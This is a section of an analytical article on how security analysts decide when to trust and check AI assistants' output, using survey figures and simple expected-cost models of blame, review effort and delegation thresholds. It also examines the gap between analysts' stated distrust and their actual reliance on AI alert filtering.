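Of those surveyed, 24% said their employers often or very often expect them to act on AI output without fully understanding how the AI produced it, and another 40% said this happens sometimes. 65% spent more time than a year earlier deciding when to trust AI recommendations, and 63% spent more time checking AI output. Among people whose stress had increased because of AI, 74% spent more time checking, compared with 57% of those whose stress had decreased. The extra checking may have caused the stress, or people with less reliable tools may have had more of both.

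### How blame changes what an analyst checks

An analyst who expects blame may check more than the employer wants, because the two face different consequences. As derived earlier, a review is worthwhile for the employer when the expected loss it prevents exceeds its cost.

The analyst draws the same salary either way, and so compares the effort of a check, w, with the personal cost of blame for an error, B. With p for the assistant's reliability and m for the share of errors that reviewers miss, as before, a check is worthwhile for the analyst when

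(1 − p) × (1 − m) × B > w

In the earlier example of blocking addresses, the assistant was wrong 5% of the time and reviewers caught 80% of its errors. A review cost $10 and prevented $8 of expected loss, so the employer should delegate. Now suppose the analyst would pay $100 to avoid the blame for a wrong block and $1 to avoid the effort of a check. A check then prevents $4 of expected blame for $1 of effort, so the analyst checks. The employer's delegation threshold is 93.75% reliability, while the analyst's is 98.75%. Between those thresholds, it is rational for the analyst to make checks that cost the employer more than they save.

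The waste is only $2 per block here, but it can be much larger if checking delays an urgent response. Suppose an assistant is right about isolating servers 99% of the time, a wrong isolation costs $50,000, and ransomware does $5,000 of damage during each review. Each review prevents $400 of expected loss and costs $5,010. An analyst will still check if managers would blame them for a wrong isolation but not for the delay.

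Too little blame can lead analysts to check too little. When the assistant is right about isolations only 60% of the time and no attack is spreading, a review is worth $16,000 to the employer, but an analyst who faces no consequences has no selfish reason to do it. The analyst's and employer's thresholds match when the ratio of the analyst's personal cost from an error to the effort of checking equals the ratio of the employer's loss to the cost of a review. In these examples, the analyst's personal cost would be $20 for a wrong block and $5,000 for a wrong isolation. The 21% in ISC2's survey who said accountability depends on severity may work under a similar arrangement, though respondents weren't asked how it varies.

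Blame can also make people follow an AI that they don't trust. An analyst may get blamed for following wrong advice (B₁) or for overriding right advice (B₂). To minimise expected blame, the analyst should follow the advice when

p > B₁ / (B₁ + B₂)

If analysts are blamed three times as much for overriding right advice as for following wrong advice, this threshold is 25%. An analyst will then follow advice that has only a 40% chance of being right, which is over-reliance without overtrust. If the ratio is reversed, the threshold is 75%, and the analyst will reject much advice that is probably right. ISC2 asked only about errors that follow an AI's recommendation, so its 50% figure doesn't show which way blame pushes analysts.

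No study described here measured this effect in security analysts, and the evidence from other settings is mixed. Accountability for accuracy reduced reliance on automation in the experiment by Skitka and colleagues, but Johnson suspected that people under pressure deferred to an AI to share the responsibility.

Sivesind recommends that employers reward thorough validation instead of speed. This would help where analysts check too little but make things worse where fear of blame already leads them to check too much. A centre could instead judge analysts by whether they followed an agreed rule for each type of task. An analyst who delegated blocks under that rule would not be at fault for the one in twenty that turned out to be wrong.

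### When stated distrust and behaviour conflict

Few of Boughton and Reid's participants reported high trust in AI, but 84% said it successfully filters or reduces irrelevant alerts. One said their team's queue had fallen from 500 alerts a day to 50. Unless someone checks a sample of the other 450, that team has delegated 90% of its triage to software. Analysts may not think of filtering as trusting an AI, because they never see the alerts it removes, whereas they notice its recommendations because they have to decide on each one.

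Analysts who say they distrust AI assistants in general may still rely heavily on particular outputs. A sceptical analyst with forty alerts waiting, for example, may approve them all. Malamas and Koutras describe analysts as adjusting their reliance from moment to moment, depending on urgency, how serious they think a mistake would be and their past experience with the tool.

People may also trust a tool but not use it. Slavova and Zhauniarovich interviewed 15 analysts, data scientists and departmental leaders at a large international financial organisation and found a gap between the AI tools available and those in use. The barriers they list include mistrust, poor feedback mechanisms, a lack of domain knowledge and fears about job security. An analyst who avoids a tool because it might replace them may believe that it works very well, so low use doesn't prove undertrust.

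Analysts' behaviour is more useful than their stated views for estimating a centre's losses, because an attack gets through when someone accepts a wrong verdict, whatever that person thinks of AI. Stated views are more useful for predicting what analysts will do when conditions change. The analysts at eSentire, for example, rarely asked GPT-4 for a verdict, but they also couldn't give it confidential data. If the company lifted that restriction, those who had held back only because of it would probably ask for more verdicts, while those who wanted to keep the decision for themselves would not.

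A general statement such as "I don't trust AI" is of little use for judging calibration, and so is a bare count of approvals. An analyst's trust is calibrated for isolations if, for example, they estimate that the assistant is right in 60% of cases and a reviewed sample matches that estimate. If the same analyst still approves every isolation, the centre should look for the cause in the workload, the rules or the way it assigns blame, because training the analyst to be more sceptical would not remove it.
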